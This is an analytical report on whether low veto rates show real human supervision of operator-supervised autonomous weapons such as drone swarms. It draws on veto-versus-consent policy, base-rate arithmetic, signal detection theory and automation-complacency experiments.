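# What Low Veto Rates Show About Human Supervision of Autonomous Weapons

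## Vetoes, silence and the two readings of a low veto rate

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human operator watches and can stop it. Some of these weapons announce each engagement (an attack on a particular target) shortly before carrying it out, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. The objection is called a veto, and the time available for it is the veto window.

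Weapons that can fire without a person triggering each shot have existed for decades. One example is the US Army's Patriot air defence system in its automatic mode. The number of machines per person is now changing. Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

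If the operators of such a system almost never veto anything, the machine may be choosing its targets well, or the operators may have stopped checking. The number of vetoes can be the same in either case.

### How a supervised engagement runs

In a hypothetical mission, twenty drones search a stretch of road for enemy armoured vehicles, with one operator at a screen some distance away. Before launch, a commander set the area, the hours and the kind of target.

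A drone's camera first detects something warm and about the size of a truck. Software then classifies the object by comparing it with the classes it learned in training, and labels it "armoured vehicle", perhaps with a score for how well it fits. The system announces on the operator's screen that a drone is about to attack, and shows the label, the location and a picture. The operator can cancel the attack during the veto window, while a countdown runs. Unless the operator cancels, the drone executes the attack by diving when the countdown ends.

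*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. The swarm's commander approved a type of vehicle on a stretch of road. No human learns that this particular vehicle is the target until the announcement, so the veto window is the only time anyone has to judge it. The operator also judges it largely from what the machine supplies, so if the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank, the screen labels it a tank.

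### Consent and veto

The alternative to a veto is consent, where the weapon attacks only if the operator approves. Under consent, the same drone would circle until the operator pressed a button, and if the operator never did, it would eventually fly home.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input, but its operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition doesn't set a minimum time for operators to veto an engagement.

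A swarm that attacked vehicles unless a human vetoed the strike would need three senior officials to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The same swarm would not need their approval if it attacked only with a human's consent. The Department also exempts some veto systems, chiefly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks and that aim at objects rather than people. These 2023 rules may change, because in 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

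The same machine can work by veto or by consent. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", the usual term for a veto. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which is consent, or a human "in the loop". An operator who stayed silent would allow a strike under the first description but prevent it under the second.

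*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" set no standard for the quality of human involvement, and that which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if the loop is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Likewise, the swarm's commander, who chose the road and the hour, could claim to be in the loop for every strike. For this report, it is simpler to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

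That default matters most when the operator is in doubt. An operator who cannot decide whether the vehicle is a tank does nothing, which spares the vehicle under consent but lets the drone attack under veto.

### Basic terms

Say the swarm announces 1,000 engagements in a month and its operators veto four.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rate | The share of announced engagements that operators stop | 4 in 1,000, or 0.4% |
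| Error base rate | The share of announced engagements that should not go ahead, whether or not anyone notices | 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are tractors or friendly trucks: 1% |
| Catch rate | The share of wrong engagements that the operator vetoes | Operators stop 3 of those 10: 30% |
| False veto | A veto of an engagement that was in fact correct | The fourth veto spares a real enemy tank |
| Rubber-stamping | Letting machine decisions pass without a check that could have changed the outcome | An operator lets the countdowns run out and never opens a picture |
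| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated output over other available evidence | The picture shows a hay trailer, the label reads "armoured vehicle", and the operator goes with the label |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant | After a quiet week the operator opens one picture in fifty |

Of the three rates, only the veto rate can be read directly from the system's log. The other two require finding out which engagements were wrong, and after a strike the best evidence may be a burnt-out wreck. In this example seven wrong attacks went through, but the same four vetoes could have come from a swarm that made four mistakes and an operator who caught them all.

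"Wrong" also needs a standard. A reasonable starting point is the Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement," which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

Automation bias and complacency are easy to confuse. In the table, the first operator looked at the evidence but deferred to the label, while the second mostly did not look. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report that researchers long treated the two as separate problems. Their paper, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviews the experiments on both and proposes a single model based on attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. One person supervising twenty drones is in roughly that position.

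### What an operator's silence can mean

The log records each veto with a time and presumably a name. If the operator does not veto, the log shows only an announcement followed by an execution, and at least five different things could have happened between the two.

- The operator checked the target and agreed with the machine.
- The operator checked and was unsure, and the countdown settled the matter.
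- The operator did not look, perhaps because another drone needed attention or because the last two hundred announcements had been fine.
- The operator looked, began to suspect a mistake and ran out of time.
- The operator thought the attack was wrong but felt unable to object, for instance because a superior wanted the road cleared or because an earlier false veto had gone down badly.

Only the first is a decision in favour of the attack. An operator who studied the picture for the whole veto window leaves the same record as one who was out of the room, so it would be a mistake to describe 996 unvetoed engagements as 996 approvals.

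Requiring consent provides better evidence of supervision because each attack leaves a recorded act, though how much better is debatable. Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She objected that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. An operator with a veto stays silent for much the same reasons. A recorded approval shows that someone was there to press the button, but it does not show what they considered.

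### Accurate automation or rubber-stamping

On the accurate-automation reading, operators rarely object because the weapon rarely makes mistakes. The Department of Defense requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, so a weapon should have a low error rate by the time it reaches a unit. Commanders then narrow its task by restricting the type of target, the area and the hours, or by using it only where there are no civilians. An operator with a small picture and a few seconds may have little to add, and may not be the better judge anyway. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that weighs human control against certification of the weapon, argues that designers often cannot tell whether a person or a machine should be in charge of a function. On this view, a high veto rate would be a bad sign, because it would mean either that the machine errs a lot or that operators keep stopping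 correct engagements. A false veto can also kill people, if the target was a missile on its way to a ship.

The rubber-stamping reading attributes a low veto rate to the operator's working conditions. Announcements arrive one after another, nearly all of them look right, and the operator has little time to veto each one while also minding other drones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that under these conditions operators "approve rather than decide", and that this is due more to the structure of the job than to the people doing it. It cites *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) for the claim that decades of automated air defence have made this reduced role seem normal.

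ARI adds that software trained in one setting can be wrong with high confidence in another, with no warning to the operator. The Pentagon's Maven system, which analyses surveillance images, was trained on data from Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. If something similar happened to the swarm, its error rate would jump while its announcements looked the same. An operator who was rubber-stamping would stay silent, and the veto rate would remain reassuringly low.

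Both readings can be true of the same operator on the same day, and the first may well cause the second, because people who supervise a machine that is nearly always right learn that checking is a waste of effort. NASA slides on failures of automation describe a general trade-off in which a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails. Neither reading covers the case where an operator examines every picture carefully and still misses the errors because nothing on the screen would reveal them.

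### Sharkey's objection to the short veto

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks a brief chance to veto is worse than a weak safeguard. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sorts control into five levels, drawing on the fuller treatment in *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016).

1. A human deliberates about a target and then starts the attack.
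2. The program offers a list of targets and a human chooses among them.
3. The program picks the target and a human must approve.
4. The program picks the target and a human has a limited time to veto.
5. The program picks the target and attacks with no human involvement.

The swarm sits at level 4. Sharkey accepts level 1, would accept level 2 if the human really deliberates, and rejects the rest.

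The argument against level 4 rests on a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Deliberate thinking takes time and attention, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. When time is short, automatic thinking takes over, and it tends to accept suggestions, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks like a combatant, until a glance around shows that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey argues that a short veto window reinforces automation bias, because the operator has no time for that glance and falls back on the machine's suggestion. Sharkey also objects on legal grounds that a system that attacks unless someone intervenes reverses the presumption in the laws of war that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

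The legal point seems strong. The psychological one is plausible, but the experiment Sharkey cites, by the engineer Mary Cummings, tested level 3, where operators had to approve each recommendation. Operators supervising Tomahawk missiles still became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. This is evidence against relying on consent as much as against relying on a veto, and the claim that a short veto window makes the problem worse is an inference. That claim also covers only short windows, and how short is too short is disputed. ARI, which shares most of Sharkey's worries, wants Congress to require at least five seconds. The group calls this a "human in the loop" rule, but a delay before an autonomous attack is only a veto window unless the weapon also waits for approval.

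Defenders of the veto can reply that people do not judge an emergency brake by how often passengers pull it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, writes that interfaces let operators intervene when other forms of control falter or events depart from the plan. An operator who cannot properly assess any single announcement might still notice that the swarm has attacked three tractors in a row and call off the remaining attacks. That would be very valuable even if it were the only veto in a year. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) take a middle position, keeping Sharkey's ladder with small changes but letting the required level depend on the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task. Under this approach, a veto might be enough for shooting down missiles at sea but far too little for an attack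 on a street with people in it.

The brake analogy holds only if the brake works. A rarely used veto is worth very little unless operators would use it when something went wrong. If they would not, it could even do harm by leading commanders to accept a less reliable weapon because a human is there to catch its mistakes. The dispute therefore depends largely on the catch rate, which a count of vetoes does not measure.

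### The missing public record

No military appears to have published veto counts for a weapon of this kind. A figure may exist in an overlooked test report, but no known public data series would let an outsider calculate the veto rate, let alone the catch rate.

Armed forces may well have the data. The Department of Defense makes its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for standards on collecting data after a weapon enters service, but that provision does not mention vetoes or publication. The department also wants the underlying technology to be auditable by "relevant personnel". Armed forces have a reason to keep veto data secret, since a record of what operators stop and what they let through would help an enemy design decoys.

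The evidence on how to read a low veto rate is therefore indirect. It comes from arithmetic, laboratory studies of people who monitor other kinds of automation, investigations of weapons that hit the wrong target, and later checks, in civilian institutions, of decisions that nobody had objected to.

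## What the arithmetic of a veto count can and cannot show

Operators stop some engagements that are wrong and some that are correct, and the veto rate lumps the two together. Let e stand for the error base rate, h for the catch rate and f for the false-veto rate, which is the share of correct engagements that operators stop. Wrong engagements make up a share e of all announcements, and operators stop a share h of those. Correct engagements make up the remaining 1 − e, and operators stop a share f of those. The veto rate v is the sum:

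v = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The log gives only v, so anyone who wants to know h has one equation with three unknowns.

### Two crews with fifty vetoes each

Two hypothetical crews each supervise 10,000 engagements. Crew A has an accurate machine and catches most of its mistakes. Crew B's machine makes ten times as many mistakes, and the crew misses nearly all of them.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
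| Wrong engagements announced | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong engagements vetoed | 45 | 40 |
| Correct engagements vetoed | 5 | 10 |
| Total vetoes | 50 | 50 |
| Veto rate (v) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Error base rate (e) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catch rate (h) | 90% | 8% |
| False-veto rate (f) | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Wrong strikes carried out | 5 | 460 |

The veto counts don't distinguish the crews, yet Crew B lets through 92 times as many wrong strikes. Reviewing the vetoes wouldn't help much either, because Crew B has good judgement on the rare occasions when it intervenes. Its vetoes were right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for Crew A's.

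Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The share of people who test positive corresponds to the veto rate, the true prevalence to e, and the share of sick people whom the test detects to h. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that this model has three parameters but the data provide only one piece of information. To estimate the parameters, a researcher has to bring in outside knowledge about them and be able to justify it. Many researchers skip this step. In a review they cite of 69 prevalence studies that lacked a fully reliable test, no study estimated the true prevalence or indicated how accurate its tests were.

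A single observed rate rules out some possibilities. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard correction for test errors and shows that some combinations of test properties could never have produced the observed rate. In the veto equation, v is a weighted average of h and f, so it must lie between them. If v is 0.5%, f must also be tiny unless most of the engagements were wrong, but h can still be anything from 0 to 100%. A low veto rate is therefore decent evidence that operators seldom veto correct strikes, though people usually cite it as evidence of something else.

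### What an independent estimate of errors would add

Suppose investigators work out the error rate, e, without relying on the operators. The vetoes that caught errors can't outnumber all the vetoes, so e·h is at most the veto rate, v, and the share of errors caught, h, is at most v/e. For Crew B, that limit is 0.5% divided by 5%, or 10%, so at least 450 of its 500 wrong engagements must have gone ahead. The investigators can establish this without examining individual vetoes.

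For Crew A the same division gives 100%, which doesn't limit the catch rate. Its 50 vetoes might have stopped all 50 errors, or they might have stopped 50 correct strikes while every error went through. So an estimate of e can show that a crew caught few errors, but not that it caught most of them. To show that Crew A caught most of them, the investigators would also need to know what share of its vetoes were right. Multiplying that share (90%) by v/e gives the catch rate.

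A modest audit could supply the estimate. If investigators drew 500 executed strikes at random from each crew and could determine whether each one was wrong, they would expect to find about 23 wrong strikes from Crew B and probably none from Crew A. They could also measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors among the announcements.

The value of e depends on what is on the road as well as on the software, so a figure from the weapon's acceptance tests may not hold in use, though it would be easier to get because the testers know what every target is. Suppose the software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a test range where half the vehicles are tanks, about 1% of its announcements are wrong. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, 51% of the same software's announcements are wrong.

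Lewis and Torgerson describe a secondary blood test for bovine tuberculosis that detects about 91% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones. In an English herd where they estimated that about 1% of the animals had the disease, a positive result meant only a 20% chance of infection. Air traffic controllers have the same problem. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that in some systems that warn of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false, partly because real conflicts are rare.

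The software itself may also perform worse in a new setting, as Maven did in Ukraine. Diagnostic tests can do the same, and Lewis and Torgerson advise considerable caution with manufacturers' figures. Limiting a swarm to a road that only tanks use may improve e more than a better classifier would. If a commander sends the swarm somewhere busier, the test results may no longer apply, and the commander may not know it.

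### Missing outcomes

An auditor needs to know which engagements were wrong, but the decisions themselves sometimes make that impossible to find out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) illustrates it with lending, where a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have failed to appear or committed another crime.

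After a veto, the drone flies on and the vehicle drives away, so the log won't show whether the strike would have been wrong. An operator who vetoes a strike on an enemy tank, believing it to be a farmer's tractor, may not learn of the mistake and may repeat it the next day.

A bank that approves a loan finds out if the borrower defaults, but an armed force that approves a strike may not find out whether the target was valid. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own camera, and if the wreck lies behind enemy lines, nobody may ever visit it. The truth can therefore remain unknown whether the operator approves or vetoes a strike, so an armed force could run a swarm for months without learning much about e.

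In another respect the problem is easier than with loans, because whether a vehicle is a tank is already a fact when the drone announces the attack, while repayment lies in the future and never happens without a loan. A second drone could follow a vetoed vehicle, and analysts could review the stored footage. Some outcomes would stay hypothetical, such as how many bystanders a vetoed strike would have hurt, but an armed force willing to pay for the checks could establish many of the others.

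The estimate would still depend on which strikes investigators can check. Suppose they can verify 2,000 of Crew B's 9,950 executed strikes, mostly on ground that friendly troops now hold, and find 20 wrong ones. Assuming the same error rate for the remaining strikes gives a total of about 100, but the true number is 460 because errors were more common where the investigators couldn't go. Without any assumption about the unchecked strikes, they can conclude only that the total is between 20 and 7,970.

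*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with a harder version, in which the person who decides has seen something that the records leave out. For example, an operator might veto a strike because of a radio message about a friendly convoy. Two engagements with identical pictures in the log would then differ in a way that no later analyst can see. Here the paper derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of scoring mistakes. To get a single answer, it has to assume that, among cases with the same records, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome was, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A crew that vetoes every strike near a school breaks the second condition, because it leaves no executed strikes near schools to learn from.

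### Zero vetoes and the rule of three

Some crews may never veto anything. If the underlying veto rate is v, the chance of seeing no vetoes in n independent engagements is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for v gives about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 engagements without a veto, then, one can say with 95% confidence that the underlying veto rate is below about 0.3%.

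Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. The result is an upper limit on how common a side effect could be, and a poor estimate of how common it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some unobserved side effects seem more common than they are.

It is tempting to read the 0.3% as a limit on the machine's errors, but it only limits the vetoes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of medical studies, advises readers who come across "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Here the operator is the one doing the looking. Since e·h can't exceed v, the error base rate is at most 3/n divided by the catch rate:

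| Catch rate | Highest error base rate compatible with no vetoes in 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 0.33% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0% | no limit |

With an excellent operator, a thousand silent engagements are good news about the machine. With nobody at the screen they say nothing about it.

The rule also assumes that the engagements are independent, as patients in a drug trial more or less are. Twenty drones running the same software over the same road are more like one patient examined twenty times. A thousand announcements about the same few types of vehicle in the same weather probably carry much less information than a thousand independent ones would, so the true ceiling should be higher than 3/n.

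### When an attentive operator should veto

An operator who becomes quicker to object will stop more strikes that should be stopped and more that should go ahead, so the catch rate and the false-veto rate rise together. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Recent papers that apply the theory to the supervision of AI include *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026).

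Each announcement gives the operator some evidence of error, such as an odd outline or wheels where there should be tracks. *Beyond detection rate*, which introduces the theory to researchers who study sustained attention, places all such evidence on a single scale. Wrong strikes tend to score higher than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The operator's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the operator can't tell the groups apart. The operator vetoes any strike that scores above a point called the criterion. An operator who lowers the criterion catches more errors but also stops more correct strikes. Only a higher d′ lets the operator catch more errors without stopping more correct strikes.

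Better operators and better screens can both raise d′. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Telling an operator to be stricter mostly moves the criterion and meets none of these requirements.

Under the usual assumption that both groups follow normal curves of equal width, Crew A's results imply a d′ of about 4.6, and Crew B's about 1.7. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) treats a d′ of 3 as a high ability to discriminate. An operator with a d′ of 3 who kept false vetoes as rare as Crew A's would catch only about 39% of the errors. The normal-curve assumption is least reliable this far into the tails, and some errors are so blatant that anyone would catch them. Still, a crew that claims both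 a tiny veto rate and a high catch rate is claiming a very high ability to discriminate.

Where should the criterion be? Douer and Meyer, who are industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, give the standard formula for the choice with the best expected result. Applied to vetoes, it is:

required likelihood ratio = (1 − e)/e × (cost of a false veto / cost of letting an error through)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the engagement is wrong, divided by its probability if the engagement is correct. The first factor on the right is the prior odds that the engagement is correct. The operator sees only engagements that the machine has chosen, so e already reflects the machine's judgement.

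Suppose 1% of announcements are wrong, and vetoing a correct announcement is as bad as letting a wrong one stand. The operator should then veto only on evidence that is at least 99 times as likely when the announcement is wrong as when it is right. Say an odd outline appears in half of all pictures of tractors and in a tenth of all pictures of tanks. The outline is five times as likely with a tractor as with a tank, and most people would find it suspicious. But tanks outnumber tractors 99 to 1 among the announcements, so a vehicle with that outline has only about a 5% chance of being a tractor. On these assumptions, an operator who notices the outline, thinks about it and stays silent has made the right choice.

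Treating a wrong strike and a false veto as equally bad is hard to defend when the strike kills a farmer and the veto lets one truck escape. In missile defence, equal weighting may be reasonable, or may even understate the harm of a false veto. The table below shows what an operator with a d′ of 2.3 should do over 10,000 engagements, of which 100 are wrong.

| Cost of a wrong strike | Required likelihood ratio | Errors caught | False vetoes | Veto rate |
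|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false veto | 99 | 20 | 8 | 0.3% |
| 10 times a false veto | 9.9 | 56 | 158 | 2.1% |
| 99 times a false veto | 1 | 87 | 1,238 | 13% |

The operator in the top row is attentive and rational, rarely vetoes, and lets 80 of the 100 errors through. This low veto rate doesn't fit either of the usual explanations, that the machine is especially accurate or that the operator has stopped checking.

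The same table is a problem for anyone who defends a very low veto rate on these grounds. If the machine errs 1% of the time and its operators care ten times as much about wrong strikes as about false vetoes, they should stop about 2% of engagements. A rate of 0.3% would mean that they were inattentive, could see very little, or considered killing a civilian no worse than letting a truck escape. A low veto rate is easier to defend if the machine is more accurate. With one error in a thousand and the same tenfold weighting, the ideal operator makes about ten vetoes in 10,000 engagements, and about eight of those are false.

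Operators with poor sensitivity should veto even less often. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the criterion that maximises the share of correct answers as the natural logarithm of the prior odds, divided by d′ and measured from the midpoint between the two groups. With 1% errors, the criterion is 2 standard deviations above the midpoint for a d′ of 2.3, and 4.6 above it for a d′ of 1. An operator with a d′ of 1 who followed the formula would catch about two errors in every 100,000, so in practice they would never veto anything, and would be right not to. The sensible response is to improve the screen or find another safeguard.

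### How much the operator adds

Douer and Meyer have tried to put a number on the human's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the outcome remains uncertain to someone who already knows what the machine decided. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

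H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Z is the outcome, here whether the weapon attacks an object or leaves it alone. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. If Y is the machine's classification of the object, the human's share of responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that is left once one knows Y. The share is 0 if the machine's classification settles the outcome every time, and 1 if the outcome has nothing to do with the classification. "Responsibility" here means causal influence, which is different from legal or moral blame.

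Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon that finds and classifies targets itself, with a human who has the final say, is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. When the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the human's, the human's share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times the human's, the share is close to zero. The share is much higher if the human weighs the consequences very differently from the designers. When the human's and the machine's criteria differ more than tenfold, it rises to between 40% and 50% even if the machine is three times as sensitive, because the human has good reason to overrule a machine set to the designers' priorities. An operator who worries about civilians far more than the designers did would have such a reason, and ought to veto more.

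Douer and Meyer's measure is the same for consent and for a veto, because in both cases the human has the same information and chooses between the same two outcomes. Only the button press differs. They conclude that the difference between the two arrangements isn't always as large as people think. However, their model leaves out time, and Sharkey's whole objection to the veto is about time. The model also assumes that the human and the machine observe unrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. A swarm operator who looks at a picture from the drone's own camera has much less independent information to add.

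The measure also doesn't account for whether the human was right. Suppose each crew's swarm examined 50,000 objects, announced attacks on 10,000 of them and left the rest alone. The formula then gives both Crew A and Crew B a share of about 1.3%, because it depends on how often operators depart from the machine's decision, regardless of which attacks they stop. It doesn't reflect the stakes either, so an operator with a share of 1% might still have prevented the strike that mattered most. The measure is better used as a warning about operators who can't influence much than as a score for how well they supervise.

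In their 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students had to accept or reject rectangles of varying height. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of sound items. A red or green light showed how an automatic classifier had labeled each item. Half the students had an easy version of the task (a d′ of 2.3) and half had a hard one (a d′ of 1). Every student judged 100 items with a good classifier and 100 with a poor one.

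| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Human share predicted by the model | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model did fairly well except where weak students had a strong classifier. These students should have deferred to the classifier nearly always, but they kept overruling it. Their combined d′ with the classifier was 2.0, and they could have reached 2.3 by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence and report that earlier experiments found the same thing.

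This is the opposite of rubber-stamping and gives some support to the accurate-automation reading. But if the machine is that much better than the operator at telling targets apart, the operator isn't much of a safeguard, so a commander couldn't cite the low veto rate as proof of a good machine and also count on the supervision.

The experiment was very different from supervising a weapon, though. Four in ten items were defective, and the students had up to half a minute for each one, had nothing else to do, and learned after every item whether they had been right. They still trusted themselves too much, but people might behave quite differently when errors are rare and nobody ever tells them the answer.

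### Telling good advice from bad

The value of a veto depends on whether a person can tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) built a signal detection model of this ability and applied it to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time.

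Their model covers cases where the AI's advice contradicts what the person already thinks. On average, people adopted 34% of correct advice (the hit rate) and 20% of incorrect advice (the false alarm rate). Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, with a strong bias towards keeping one's own opinion. So people rejected 80% of incorrect advice mainly because they rejected most advice.

Berger and colleagues compared people who received an AI's advice with an arrangement in which a human and the AI judge each case separately and a second human breaks any tie. Separate judging was more accurate overall in all ten datasets, by up to 6.6 percentage points, because the AI was usually right. But when the AI was wrong, separate judging did about 12 points worse than people who had received the AI's advice. An armed force that chose its procedures by overall accuracy could easily end up with one that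 catches fewer of the machine's errors.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how often an operator using independent judgement would veto. Over 10,000 engagements with 100 errors, an operator who judges 80% of targets correctly without help, and who treats the machine's label as Berger's participants treated advice, would catch 64 of the errors and wrongly stop about 1,300 correct strikes. That is a veto rate of nearly 14%. Even an operator who judged 99% of targets correctly without help would veto about 1.4% of engagements, almost three times the rate of either crew.

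Real operators would presumably defer more to a machine that is right 99% of the time than these participants did to one that was right 77% of the time, and they should. But the participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a swarm operator sees the label "armoured vehicle" from the start. When a log shows a veto rate of a fraction of a percent, the operators are probably relying on the machine for most of the judgement rather than forming a separate opinion of each target and acting on it.

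## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

In a laboratory, experimenters decide when the machine will be wrong, so they can measure the catch rate by counting. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms. More recently, political scientists have used a task closer to choosing targets.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

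Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participant had to notice it.

Reliability here meant the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants it stayed at either 87.5% or about 56%, and for others it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about a third of the routine's failures on average, compared with roughly four-fifths for those with alternating reliability.

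How well people monitor automation depends on its level of reliability as well as its steadiness. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a related experiment by May and colleagues (1993) in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with the less reliable automation, they did worse than people who did the monitoring entirely by hand.

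The effect disappeared when Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks. People who only had to monitor the automated routine caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. The effect is therefore weaker evidence for the rubber-stamping reading than it looks. An operator whose whole job is to check announcements is in a much better position to catch errors than one who also reroutes drones and answers the radio.

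A swarm's operator should have one advantage over the participants in the simulator, because the swarm's mistakes appear among its other reports and the operator at least knows where to look. The simulator's routine failed silently, so participants had to find the problem without a prompt.

### One failure in half an hour

A routine that misses one malfunction in eight is less reliable than anything an armed force would want to field. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made failure much rarer. Their automation failed once in a 30-minute session, and they recorded whether each participant noticed.

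One group did the steering, fuel and engine tasks together. Another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple vigilance task, watching a display for an occasional signal. People with all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the single failure than people who monitored the engines without automation. They were also more likely to notice it in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten.

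The simple vigilance task showed the same decline, even though those participants had nothing else to do. People who monitored only the engines did equally well early and late. It seems a person can lose track of a machine by having too much to do or too little of interest to look at. A swarm operator could easily have both problems in one shift, with long empty stretches followed by six announcements at once.

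*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone. That seems right, but a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect, and how far short it falls matters more. Molloy and Parasuraman saw vigilance drop within 30 minutes.

### The optimal-sampling objection

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, objected to the word "complacency". They wrote that calling someone complacent blames them for missing a signal, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

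They argue that a missed failure isn't enough to show complacency. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all continuously and has to divide the time between them. The best division depends on how often each one goes wrong and how serious it would be to miss a failure. Even someone who follows the best schedule will miss some failures that happen while they are looking at something else. To show complacency, one has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checked less often than that.

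For example, suppose a swarm announces an engagement every 20 seconds and an operator needs 30 seconds to check a picture properly. The operator can check at most two announcements in three. If nothing indicates which announcements are suspicious, even a conscientious operator will miss at least a third of the errors, and the fault lies with whoever set the pace.

Merritt and colleagues make the related complaint that inferring complacency from a missed error is circular when complacency is also supposed to have caused the error. Researchers have since tried to measure people's checking directly.

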